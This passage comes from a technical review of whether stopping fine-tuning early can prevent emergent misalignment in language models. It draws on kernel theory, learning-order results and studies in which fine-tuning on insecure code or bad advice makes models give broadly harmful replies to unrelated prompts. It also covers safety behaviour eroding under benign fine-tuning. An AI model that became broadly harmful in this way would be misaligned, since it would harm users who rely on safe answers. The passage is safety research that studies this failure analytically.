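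A run counted as kernel-like if it passed three tests. A kernel model using the pretrained gradients had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, the linearized network had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel had to change by less than a set amount. Eight of the 14 tasks passed consistently. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds, and recovering half of the improvement is a lenient standard, so a kernel-like run could still involve a good deal of nonlinear change.

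The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On one sentiment task with 16 examples per class, the kernel model scored 88.3% and the fine-tuned model 89.0%. On a task that involved sorting questions by type, where the prompt was a single colon, the scores were 56.0% and 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem that a wide network behaves like a kernel model if the pretrained model can already nearly solve the task with the given prompt, because fine-tuning then has little left to change. A model already trained as an assistant doesn't normally give bad medical advice or write insecure code, so the datasets that cause emergent misalignment seem unlikely to meet this condition.

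Malladi and colleagues also show that if ordinary fine-tuning behaves like a kernel, then LoRA, a common way to fine-tune language models, has almost the same kernel when its rank is high enough, because a random projection roughly preserves inner products. The theory can therefore still apply to a run that uses LoRA, but using LoRA doesn't make a run kernel-like. They also derive a kernel for the early phase of Adam, the optimizer most developers use, which rescales the step for each weight. In this phase, each weight moves by about the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. They cite a separate result that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large, including late in training.

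In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) encourage linearity by penalizing distance from the pretrained weights. They prove an upper bound on the gap between the model's real and linearized outputs, and this bound grows with training time.

In their tests with LoRA on RoBERTa-base, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 on a grammar task cut the distance moved from 0.96 to 0.35 and the gap from 1.47 to 1.12, while accuracy stayed near 80%. On a sentiment task, a penalty of 0.1 cut the distance from 2.52 to 1.59, but the gap rose from 2.79 to 3.40, and only a much stronger penalty brought the gap below its original value. Staying close to the pretrained weights therefore generally improves the linear approximation, but not always.

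These models are small by current standards. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a similar check on LLaMA-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, in support of a kernel theory for the model's output layer.

### Harm near the training data

None of these tests used harmful training data, but Li and colleagues did. They asked whether a prompt's similarity to the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicts how harmful the model's replies to that prompt become.

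They collected 822 user prompts from a public chatbot site, keeping those that a malicious assistant could plausibly answer harmfully. For each prompt, they recorded the original model's internal activity at the last token and calculated its distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from the average activity on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful data and had GPT-5.4 rate the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20, and compared distance with average harmfulness across the bins.

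Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful replies. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was only −0.07 for the original models, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

In a related comparison on four models, the average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code but −0.08 when a system prompt told the original model to be evil. This supports the view that fine-tuning does something different from switching on a general evil character, although the correlation was −0.66 for one model even with the evil prompt.

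A kernel model would produce much the same pattern, because training moves the output most on prompts with large kernel values. The average drop of 52.5% in misalignment after a change of data format also fits, because presenting advice as code probably reduces k(x, X) for conversational questions. But the new format also changes the text that the model has to learn, and therefore K and r, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

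However, the correlation doesn't show that the fine-tuned models are kernel models, because a network that learns new features would probably also generalize more to similar prompts than to dissimilar ones. Similar activity is also not the same as a large kernel value. For one weight matrix and one token, the gradient is the product of the layer's input and a signal passed back from the output, so the kernel value is the similarity of the two prompts' inputs to the layer multiplied by the similarity of their backward signals. Li and colleagues measured something close to the similarity of the inputs and left comparisons of gradients to future work.

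The correlation of −0.73 is also weaker evidence than it appears. Averaging within bins hides the variation between individual prompts, and the value comes from the best layer for each combination, though many other layers also gave clear negative correlations. In the three advice datasets, but not in insecure code, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful reply.

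Distance did not predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. Appending random tokens to standard test questions, or paraphrasing them, could change the harmfulness of the replies considerably, but the correlation with distance ranged from −0.23 to 0.07. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the harmfulness scores of other prompts did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. The original model's activity therefore contains more information about which prompts will get harmful replies than a single distance does.

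The main limitation for early stopping is that the correlation describes models at the end of training, so it doesn't show whether harmful behaviour close to the training data appears sooner than harmful behaviour further away.

### Lazy training, feature learning and the learning rate

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training lazy when the network follows its linearized version until training stops. In this regime, the weights move so little that the network's features, and so its kernel, stay nearly fixed. The alternative is feature learning, in which the features change and a fixed kernel no longer describes the network.

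Great width is one way to make training lazy, but Chizat and colleagues show that it isn't the only one. For squared error, training is lazy whenever the following quantity is much smaller than 1:

initial error × curvature of the outputs / (slope of the outputs)²

Slope and curvature here describe how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. The weights have to move further when the initial error is large and less far when the slope is steep, and higher curvature makes the linear approximation fail after a smaller move. A pretrained model that already nearly solves the task starts with a small error, which is another reason to expect kernel behaviour in that case.

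The real and linearized paths always start close together. For squared error, Chizat and colleagues' upper limit on the gap between the two models' outputs grows with the square of the number of steps, so halving a run cuts the limit to a quarter. Early stopping thus helps keep a model in the regime where the kernel theory of early stopping applies. However, the same paper's image-recognition networks performed worse when trained lazily, which suggests that ordinary training from scratch relies on feature learning. Fine-tuning depends on it less, because a pretrained model already has good features, but fine-tuning can still change them.

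The learning rate strongly affects how much they change. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each on dialogues, using a range of learning rates. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates had lower average scores on six tests of general ability unrelated to the dialogues.

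They also measured how far the features had rotated by calculating the average angle between the main directions of a layer's activity in the original and fine-tuned models. At equal loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles.

Neither result should occur in a kernel model trained with small steps. The path of such a model depends only on t, the sum of the learning rates, so halving the learning rate only doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same point. Apart from random variation in the order of examples, two runs with the same loss would be at the same point. The differences that Rofin and colleagues found imply that the larger steps were too large for the small-step approximation, that the kernel changed, or both. The rotation of the features suggests that the kernel changed.

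Their explanation starts with an experiment that varied the length of each of the first 100 steps of one model's fine-tuning and measured the loss and the rotation. Rotation grew in proportion to step length, while each further increase in length reduced the loss by less.

Suppose a step of length a lowers the loss by a − a²/2 and rotates the features by a. A step of length 1 then lowers the loss by 0.5 and rotates the features by 1, which is 2 units of rotation per unit of loss reduction. A step of length 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.375 and rotates the features by 0.5, or about 1.33 units of rotation per unit of loss reduction. If these rates persisted, the shorter steps would reach the same loss with a third less rotation.

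Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy network in which each effective weight is the product of two trainable numbers. They started it with pretrained features that only partly overlapped with those needed for a new task, and trained it until it fitted the new data almost perfectly. At a low learning rate, the network kept most of the pretrained features that the task didn't need, but at a high one it lost many of them. Greater sharpness at the starting point had a similar effect to raising the learning rate.

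Whether the kernel approximation holds for a given task can also depend on the learning rate. On a news-classification task, Malladi and colleagues found that a kernel model consistently did about as well as fine-tuning with Adam, but the fine-tuning run was not kernel-like. They suggest that a very small learning rate would have been enough to solve the task, but that the larger rate that gave the best accuracy led to more complicated dynamics.

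The number of training steps therefore doesn't measure how far a model has moved. A checkpoint at step 20 of a run with a high learning rate may have drifted further from the original model than one at step 200 of a run with a low learning rate. Multiplying the steps by the learning rate corrects for this only while training stays lazy, and matching checkpoints by training loss doesn't correct for it. Comparing checkpoints from different runs requires a direct measure of movement, such as the distance of the weights from the original model's weights or the rotation of the features.

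Rofin and colleagues found that the features rotated fastest in the first steps of fine-tuning, and that the differences between learning rates appeared early. Stopping a run with a high learning rate a little sooner would therefore prevent only a small part of the rotation. Using a lower learning rate from the start would probably prevent more.

A lower learning rate may preserve a model's abilities without also preventing misalignment. Rofin and colleagues measured lost ability, not harmful behaviour, and mostly in small models. Zhang and colleagues did measure misalignment, and found no learning-rate schedule that gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar loss.

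## Whether the task or the broad change is learned first

The case for early stopping depends on the model learning the task before its broader behaviour changes. Under a fixed kernel, each pattern in the training data has its own learning speed, but the task is not necessarily learned faster. Three linear models small enough to solve by hand show that the order depends on how the training data connect the task to the broader behaviour.

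### Two separate patterns

Suppose the fine-tuning data contain two independent patterns. Fitting one teaches the task, and fitting the other produces the broad change. The fitted share of each is again 1 − exp(−λt).

| Task eigenvalue | Broad-change eigenvalue | Time t | Task learned | Broad change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.950 | 0.259 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 0.259 | 0.950 |
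| 0.1 | 1 | 30 | 0.950 | 1.000 |

Stopping at t = 3 works well if the task has the larger eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are swapped, the model has by then learned 95% of the broad change and only 26% of the task. Training until t = 30 would be better, since it raises the task to 95% and adds only five percentage points to the broad change. To hold the broad change to 5%, training would have to stop at about t = 0.05, when the model has learned 0.5% of the task.

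Early stopping keeps the broad change small only if the model learns the task much faster than the broad change. Let r be the broad change's eigenvalue divided by the task's. When the model has learned 95% of the task, it has also learned a fraction 1 − 0.05^r of the broad change. That fraction is 78% if the model learns the task twice as fast as the broad change (r = 0.5) and 26% if it learns the task ten times as fast (r = 0.1). To keep the fraction to 5%, the model must learn the task about 58 times as fast.

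### One feature that serves both

The task and the broad change may not be separate patterns. Suppose every training example contains a character feature of size a, such as carelessness about the user's welfare, and a topic feature of size c, such as medicine. The model has one weight for each feature, u and v, both starting at zero, and the target output on every example is 1. An off-task prompt has the character feature but not the topic feature.

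The output is au + cv on a training example and au on the off-task prompt. Each gradient step moves u in proportion to a and v in proportion to c, so at any time u = as and v = cs, where s is the total pull so far. The task fit is therefore (a² + c²)s and the off-task change is a²s. Their ratio is

a² / (a² + c²)

at every time. With a = 1 and c = 2, the ratio is 0.2. The off-task change is 0.10 when the model has learned half of the task, 0.19 when it has learned 95%, and 0.20 at the end.

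Stopping early shrinks the task learning and the broad change by the same proportion. Training to the end and then halving the weight change would give the same model as stopping halfway. The ratio between the two effects changes only if the data or the features change. For example, a topic feature of size 3 would lower the ratio to 0.1, and benign examples that contain the character feature might also lower it.

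This model resembles the persona account of emergent misalignment. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, found some evidence of the overlap it assumes. They took two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code and collected clearly misaligned replies to questions unrelated to code. They then compared the gradients of those replies with the gradients of 6,000 insecure coding examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The gradient of a random insecure example was more similar to those of the misaligned replies than that of a random secure example 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model (chance is 50%). However, these gradients come from the models after fine-tuning, and the overlap may have been different at the start.

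Emergent misalignment may also spread more easily when the model has little left to learn about the topic. In a synthetic setting with five domains, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that misalignment spreads further from tasks the aligned model already did well. This may be because a competent model can fit bad answers mainly by becoming less willing to give good ones, which is relevant in every domain. In the toy model, that would correspond to a small c.

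If a model learns the task and the broad change in a fixed ratio, two runs with the same training loss should be equally misaligned, whatever their learning-rate schedules. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found no schedule that gave clearly better alignment at a similar loss. The largest advantage they saw shrank as they sampled more answers, as it would if it were mostly noise.

But that result doesn't distinguish the shared-feature model from one with two separate patterns. In a kernel model trained with small steps, two separate patterns would also give equal misalignment at equal loss, because the schedule doesn't change the path that training takes. A better test is whether the ratio of broad change to task fit stays constant within a single run.

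### Many examples with something in common

The shared-feature model treats the dataset as one example repeated. Real examples differ, and whatever they have in common gains speed from their number.

If each of 100 examples contains a shared feature of squared size 0.09 and a private feature of squared size 1 that no other example has, the private feature dominates within any one example. The kernel matrix has 1.09 on the diagonal, where each example is compared with itself, and 0.09 everywhere else.

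If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the eigenvalues of this matrix set the learning speeds. The pattern in which all the labels move together has eigenvalue 100 × 0.09 + 1 = 10. The other 99 patterns, in which the labels differ but average zero, each have eigenvalue 1. Dividing the loss by the number of examples, 100, would slow learning of every pattern by the same factor and leave the order unchanged.

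At t = 0.3, the model has learned 95% of what the labels have in common and 26% of their differences. By t = 3, it has also learned 95% of the differences, and if these are labelling errors, it has memorized them.

Suppose the common part of the labels is 1, and an off-task prompt contains only the shared feature. Its output changes by 0.855 by t = 0.3 and by 0.9 at the end of training. The label differences don't affect it, because their effects on the shared feature cancel. Stopping at t = 0.3 therefore prevents about three quarters of the memorization but only 5% of the off-task change, since the off-task prompt overlaps only with the fast pattern. In the earlier kernel example, the off-task prompt overlapped equally with a fast pattern and a slow one, so stopping prevented most of the off-task change.

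The number of examples also affects how much the model relies on the shared feature. With one example, that feature would account for 8% of the fit. With 10 examples, it would account for 47% of the part of the fit common to all of them, and with 100 examples, 90%. A faint sign of bad character that recurs in every answer could therefore outweigh much stronger details that occur once.

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed this adding-up as an explanation of why gradient descent generalizes. If examples a and b each have a private gradient component and also share a component of the same size, their sum is

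g = g_a + 2g_shared + g_b

so the step is twice as large in the shared direction. Chatterjee tested the idea by shuffling some of the labels on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The network learned the images with intact labels faster than those with corrupted ones. With a quarter or half of the labels shuffled, the intact images contributed most of the early fall in loss, and the corrupted ones took over once the network had fitted the intact ones. Early stopping worked well here because the shared pattern was the one worth keeping. The corrupted labels matter to the example, since with identical labels there would be no differences to memorize. A dataset in which every answer is bad in the same way comes close to that case.

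*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) later extended the idea to larger problems. It reports that the ImageNet photographs a network learns early have better-aligned gradients than those it learns late. On this view, how easy an example is to learn depends partly on how much the rest of the dataset resembles it.

Each update also seems to affect a narrower range of inputs as training proceeds. According to *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025), Fort and colleagues measured how the similarity between two inputs' gradients varies with the distance between the inputs. The distance at which the average similarity reached zero fell from epoch to epoch. If fine-tuning behaves the same way, its first steps affect the widest range of inputs. That would count against early stopping as a safeguard, because it keeps the first steps and discards the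 later ones.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) finds that networks first learn the single answer that best fits the training outputs, ignoring the input. This is an extreme case of learning a shared pattern. The paper proves the result for linear networks with bias terms, weights that act on every input alike. A language model might similarly begin by learning whatever its training answers have in common, regardless of the prompt, but the experiments did not test this kind of fine-tuning.

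### Spectral bias

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) found that networks learn low-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes, before high-frequency ones. They called this tendency spectral bias. When they trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, it learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest.

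*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang et al., 2019) traced spectral bias to the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel. It showed that smoother patterns are easier to learn when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured the same bias in modern image classifiers.

Spectral bias helps early stopping only if the unwanted pattern is high-frequency. Rahaman and colleagues added wave-shaped noise to the labels of a digit-recognition task. High-frequency noise had little effect on the best validation score, because the network fitted the digits before the noise. Low-frequency noise made the best score worse, so no stopping point could filter it out.

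A broad shift towards harmful answers looks more like low-frequency noise, because it changes the output in much the same way on many prompts. A model that gives bad medical advice but behaves well everywhere else has to change its behaviour abruptly between medical prompts and others. By this analogy, spectral bias favours learning the broad change first.

The analogy is loose, because frequency depends on how the inputs are arranged. When Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs along a flower-shaped curve, adding petals made high frequencies along the curve easier to learn. Similarly, if a pretrained model already represents medical prompts as very different from all others, a change confined to medicine could be smooth. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that harm spreads less to prompts that the original model represents as further from the training data.

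### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the broader tendency of training to find simple rules before, or instead of, complicated ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces its decision boundary needs. They also built a dataset in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a zero and a car in one class and a one and a truck in the other.

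Either the digit half or the vehicle half of each input was enough to identify the class, but the networks relied entirely on the digits. Randomizing the digit half reduced performance to chance, while randomizing the vehicle half made almost no difference. In a related synthetic dataset, networks relied on the simplest feature even though it could give at most 95% accuracy and the more complex features could give 100%.

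Later research has put limits on this result:

- Features that don't affect the output may still be present inside the network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines the digit-and-vehicle task and finds that networks do generally pick up the vehicle half.
- The bias may not be there from the start. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) finds no preference for simple features in a vision model after its first epoch, but a clear one at the end of training.
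- The optimizer makes a difference. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with Adam rely less on a simple misleading feature than networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.
- Some features are hard to learn for other reasons. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) shows that a network may fail to learn a feature because of its direction in the input space, however simple it is.

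The amount of data also matters. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the length of the data's description once the rule is known. With little data, a simple rule gives the shortest total. As the data grow, a more complex rule can shorten the data's description by more than its own added length, so the network moves from simple shortcuts to complex features. They also identify cases in which limiting the data keeps a network from learning complex but unreliable cues.

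*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur unusually often, and that these patterns happen to be simple. This would fit the example with 100 inputs, where the shared feature is learned faster because it recurs. The learning order would then depend more on the composition of the dataset than on any fixed notion of simplicity. It is not obvious whether "give careless answers" or "write code with this security hole" is the simpler rule, but researchers can usually count how many examples display each.

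### Stopping early can keep the wrong feature

Image classification is an established case in which models can learn an unwanted feature first. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, such as water behind a waterbird. The feature that defines the class is called the core feature.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove when a wide two-layer network learns one feature faster than others. Early in training, the network is nearly linear, and each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared size times its net association with the class.

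Suppose each of two classes has 100 images, and red appears in 90 of the first class and 10 of the second. The contribution of red grows in proportion to (90 − 10) times the squared size of the colour feature, and the contribution of the digit's shape grows in proportion to 100 times the squared size of the shape feature. Colour's contribution therefore grows faster if its squared size is more than 1.25 times that of shape. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for the kernel regime. When Yang and colleagues trained a small network on coloured digits, its output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second epoch.

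Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) show the practical consequences in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained models on three datasets with known cues: background for bird type, gender for hair colour, and negation words for whether one sentence contradicts another. They measured test accuracy on average and on the worst-performing group, usually the examples where the cue is misleading.

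| Dataset | Average, full training | Average, stopped early | Worst group, full training | Worst group, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 93.8% | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 94.6% | 41.1% | 25.0% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 82.8% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

Stopping early lowered accuracy on the bird photographs by 3.5 points on average and by 53.3 points in the worst group. The hair-colour model's accuracy barely fell on average but dropped 16.1 points in its worst group, so average accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Only the language task showed no loss.

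Early stopping preserves whatever the training objective has favoured so far, whether good or bad. It became useful when Sagawa and colleagues changed the objective to put more weight on whichever group had the highest loss. Stopping early then raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 86.0% when classifying birds and from 41.1% to 88.3% when classifying hair colour. The reweighting made the core feature more useful early in training, and stopping at that point limited overfitting to the small groups.

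Language models can show the same delay. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) fine-tuned the early language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy stopped improving around epoch 5, but accuracy on examples that contradicted a common cue kept rising until around epoch 10. A developer who stopped training when average accuracy levelled off would have kept a model that relied too heavily on the cue.

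In networks that learn features, unlike in the three linear models, learning one pattern can slow the learning of another. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer network trained on data whose labels depend on whether two inputs differ, while a third input nearly always agrees with the label. They prove that the network learns the third input first, at an exponential rate. This makes the network confident on most examples, which leaves little error to drive learning of the true rule. The true rule stays suppressed even after training that would have been long enough to learn it without the third input. The same effect could help prevent an unwanted broad change if the network learned the task first, since mastering the task would remove much of the error that would otherwise drive the broad change.

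The order is not always clear, either. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on artificial data, varying the complexity of the cue and the core feature separately. For one family of functions, built up in steps of increasing difficulty, the networks learned both features at the same time. Simpler cues delayed learning of the core feature more, and the networks retained the cue after they had fully learned the core feature. If a broad change behaves like such a cue, continuing to train until the model has learned the task won't remove it.

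### Learning order in language models

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) provides direct evidence that language models learn some behaviours faster than others. Im and Li used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, to teach Llama-2-7B to say whether it would make statements typical of various characters, such as an agreeable person or a follower of a particular moral theory. The loss fell faster for behaviours where the model's internal representations of the accepted and rejected statements were further apart. The same pattern held for Mistral-7B.

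When the model learned several behaviours together, it learned the most distinguishable ones fastest. In the last-layer case that Im and Li analyse, the first update is proportional to the average of the behaviours' difference vectors, each of which runs from the average rejected statement to the average accepted one. If two behaviours have perpendicular difference vectors of lengths 3 and 1, the first update improves the behaviour with the longer vector nine times as much as the other, because the speed again depends on the squared length.

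Im and Li's last experiment is more worrying for early stopping. Alignment training moved the accepted and rejected statements further apart, and the aligned models then learned the opposite preferences faster than the base models did. Post-training may therefore make an assistant's character one of the easiest things for later training to change. However, they reversed the preferences directly, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly character changes when the training data cover only a narrow task.

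Evidence from narrow fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. Reddy and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found a broad harmful solution to be more stable and have a lower loss than a narrow one, and Zhang and colleagues describe the broad solution as much easier to reach. A model does not necessarily learn the easier solution earlier, but these findings make it less likely that training on harmful data starts with a long stage in which the model has learned only the narrow task.

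### What the third premise requires

The model can learn the task before the broad change only if at least part of the task is separable from that change. If both depend on one feature in a fixed ratio, no stopping point improves the trade-off between them. The separable part must also be much faster to learn than the broad change, because its features are larger, appear in more examples or match the trained answers more consistently. If the network's features change during training, they must not change in a way that lets the broad change catch up.

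These conditions are most plausible when signs of bad character are faint or rare. If a harmful trait appears in a tenth of the examples, and its feature is as large as that of a task present in all of them, the model will learn the trait roughly a tenth as fast as the task. The conditions are least plausible when every answer is bad in the same way and the model already knows the subject, because the bad character is then the most widely shared pattern and most of what the model has left to learn.

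No general property of gradient descent determines whether a model learns the task or the broad change first, and Schreiber and Goldstein have observed both orders in language models. The third premise therefore depends on the particular model, dataset and training setup, and developers have to test it by measuring task performance and the broad change at successive checkpoints.

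## What training keeps changing after the task is learned

A model that gives the trained answer 95% of the time has learned its task by most standards, but its training loss is still above zero, so gradient descent keeps changing its weights. Schreiber and Goldstein often saw misalignment appear only at this stage. Several theoretical explanations for such a delay exist, but they imply different speeds for the late change, and so different benefits from stopping before it.

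### Why the weights keep growing

The linear models so far were trained with squared error, and training stopped changing them once they fitted their data. Cross-entropy, the log-probability loss used for language models, has no such stopping point. For a choice between two answers, if m is the log-odds the model gives the trained answer, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)). This is 0.049 at m = 3 and 0.00005 at m = 10, but it is never zero.

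A dataset is separable if some set of weights gives every training example a positive score. Doubling those weights doubles every score and lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights is best. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove where gradient descent goes instead. In a linear model, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

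where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training example a score of at least 1. It points in the maximum-margin direction, which gives the worst-fitted example the highest score possible for weights of a given length.

The growth is logarithmic because the slope of the loss shrinks as the fit improves. Once the score m is large, the slope is about exp(−m). If m starts at zero and grows at that rate, it equals ln(1 + t) after t steps, so steps 100 to 10,000 add only about as much as the first 100 did.

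The direction changes because the fading is uneven. An example with a score of 2 affects the weights about 55 times as strongly as one with a score of 6, so late training concentrates on the examples the model fits worst.

Suppose 99 training examples contain only a topic feature of size 2, and one contains only a character feature of size 1. If the loss is summed over examples, the model reaches 95% on the topic examples at t = 0.056, when the topic weight is 1.5 and the character weight is 0.03. The character example takes 396 times as long to reach 95%. By t = 10,000 the character weight, which is learned from that one example, has grown to 9.2 while the topic weight is 7.6, and in the limit it is twice as large as the topic weight.

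This turning is extremely slow. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls as 1/t, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks only as 1/ln t. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, 2018) prove that, for linear models with an exponential loss, taking larger steps to compensate for the shrinking gradient can improve that rate to ln t/√t. In a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues, momentum did not change the final direction, but Adam led to a different one.

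### What this does to an off-task prompt

Under squared error, the output on an off-task prompt eventually settles. Under cross-entropy, unless the prompt is orthogonal to ŵ, its score includes a term proportional to ln t, so the score keeps changing for as long as training continues.

This changes the verdict on the shared-feature model, in which every training example has a character feature of size 1 and a topic feature of size 2, and an off-task prompt has only the character feature. The off-task score still moves exactly a fifth as far as the training score. But people observe answers, and the probability of an answer levels off as its score rises. Suppose the model starts at a score of 0 on the training examples and −3 on the off-task prompt, where a higher score means a more probable harmful answer:

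| Time t | Training score | Trained answer | Off-task score | Harmful off-task answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| 4.4 | 3 | 95.3% | −2.4 | 8.3% |
| 82 | 6 | 99.8% | −1.8 | 14.2% |
| 4,407 | 10 | 99.995% | −1.0 | 26.9% |

By t = 4.4 the task is nearly learned, but most of the off-task rise has not yet happened. Early stopping can therefore help even when the task and the broad change depend on the same feature, which was impossible when outputs were measured on a linear scale. However, the late rise takes a thousand times as long as learning the task did.

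Maximum-margin bias therefore predicts slow, continued change, mainly in long runs on small datasets. Most fine-tuning covers each example only a few times. In ordinary text, several next words are usually acceptable, so the data is far from separable until the model has memorized the exact wording. Soudry and colleagues extend their theorem to cross-entropy with many classes, but to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer after the pattern of active neurons has stopped changing.

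Similar behaviour also appeared in a full network trained on small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the length of the last layer's weights doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes.

### What stopping early achieves in logistic regression

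Longer training improved the answers in that experiment, but Wu and colleagues prove that it can also ruin them. They study logistic regression, a linear model trained on cross-entropy, with more feature dimensions than training examples. The labels are random, with probabilities set by a true linear rule, so even the best predictor is sometimes wrong.

If training stops at a well-chosen time, the expected loss on new examples approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows. The model also becomes calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match the true ones. If training runs to convergence, the expected loss is infinite and the calibration error stays above a fixed level.

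For example, suppose the true answer to a question is yes 90% of the time. The best score is 2.2, which gives an average loss of 0.33. A score of 10 raises the average loss to about 1.0, because the model gives yes a probability near 1 but the answer is no one time in ten. A score of 20 raises it to about 2.0. If the weights grow without limit, the loss does too.

Continued training can cause excess errors as well as overconfidence. For one class of problems, Wu and colleagues prove that every model that fits all its training labels makes excess errors at a rate of at least about 1/√(ln n), where n is the number of examples. Going from a thousand examples to a trillion only halves that bound. For a model stopped early, the upper bound on excess errors shrinks at least as fast as roughly 1/n^(1/4) under mild conditions, so sixteen times the data is enough to halve it.

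They also examine how closely stopping matches an explicit penalty late in training. Under a common condition on the worst-fitted examples, the distance between the stopped and penalized solutions shrinks to zero, even though both solutions grow without limit. In a counterexample with only two training examples, the distance grows without limit, though very slowly. Longer training therefore does not guarantee a closer match between stopping and a penalty.

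Like the earlier risk theorems, these results require noisy labels, so they don't justify stopping early when the data are consistently harmful. Their stopping time also depends on the true rule, which is unknown. The growth of the weights does transfer, and it raises confidence on any prompt that overlaps with them.

### A fourth-power law for lost safety

A theory published in February 2026 predicts a much sharper late change. It concerns the loss of safe behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, when developers fine-tune an aligned model on harmless data. It measures safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, and assumes that the aligned model starts out matching those answers perfectly. Any small weight change Δ can then only reduce safety, by about

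½ ΔᵀFΔ

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction of weight change alters the model's answers to safety prompts. The theory then adds three assumptions, which together make up its "Alignment Instability Condition":

- **Sensitive subspace.** Nearly all of the sensitivity in F lies in a few directions.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning update almost entirely misses those directions.
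- **Curvature coupling.** The fine-tuning gradient changes along the path, and the change points partly into the sensitive subspace, with a strength of at least γ.

Let g be the fine-tuning gradient at the start and H the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. For short times, the weights have moved by

−tg + (t²/2)Hg

plus terms of order t³. The first term misses the sensitive subspace, but the second does not. Measured in units of its effect on safe answers, the drift into the subspace is at least about γt²/2. Half the square of that gives a lower bound on the safety loss of γ²t⁴/8.

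A model with two weights, x and y, illustrates this. The fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.1xy, the safety loss is 50y², and both weights start at zero. At first the gradient changes only x, so training appears not to affect safety. As x grows, the product term also changes y, and for short times x ≈ t and y ≈ 0.05t². The safety loss is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2. Stopping at t = 1 instead of t = 2 keeps half the movement in x and avoids 15/16 of the safety loss.

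If the gradient overlaps the sensitive subspace from the start, the drift grows as t and the safety loss as t². Halving the training time then divides the bound by 4 instead of 16.

According to the theory, the damage is inevitable, and a defence that only steers the first update away from sensitive directions will eventually fail. But the same formula strongly supports short training. Under a fourth-power law, the first half of a run does 6% of the damage and the last tenth does 34%. The formula can't show that a short run is safe, however, because it gives only a lower bound on the damage.

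Curvature coupling can also occur in the lazy regime, where the kernel stays fixed. Two training patterns may at first pull a sensitive weight in opposite directions with equal force. As the model fits the pattern it learns faster, that pattern's pull fades and the slower pattern's pull starts to move the weight, although no feature has changed.

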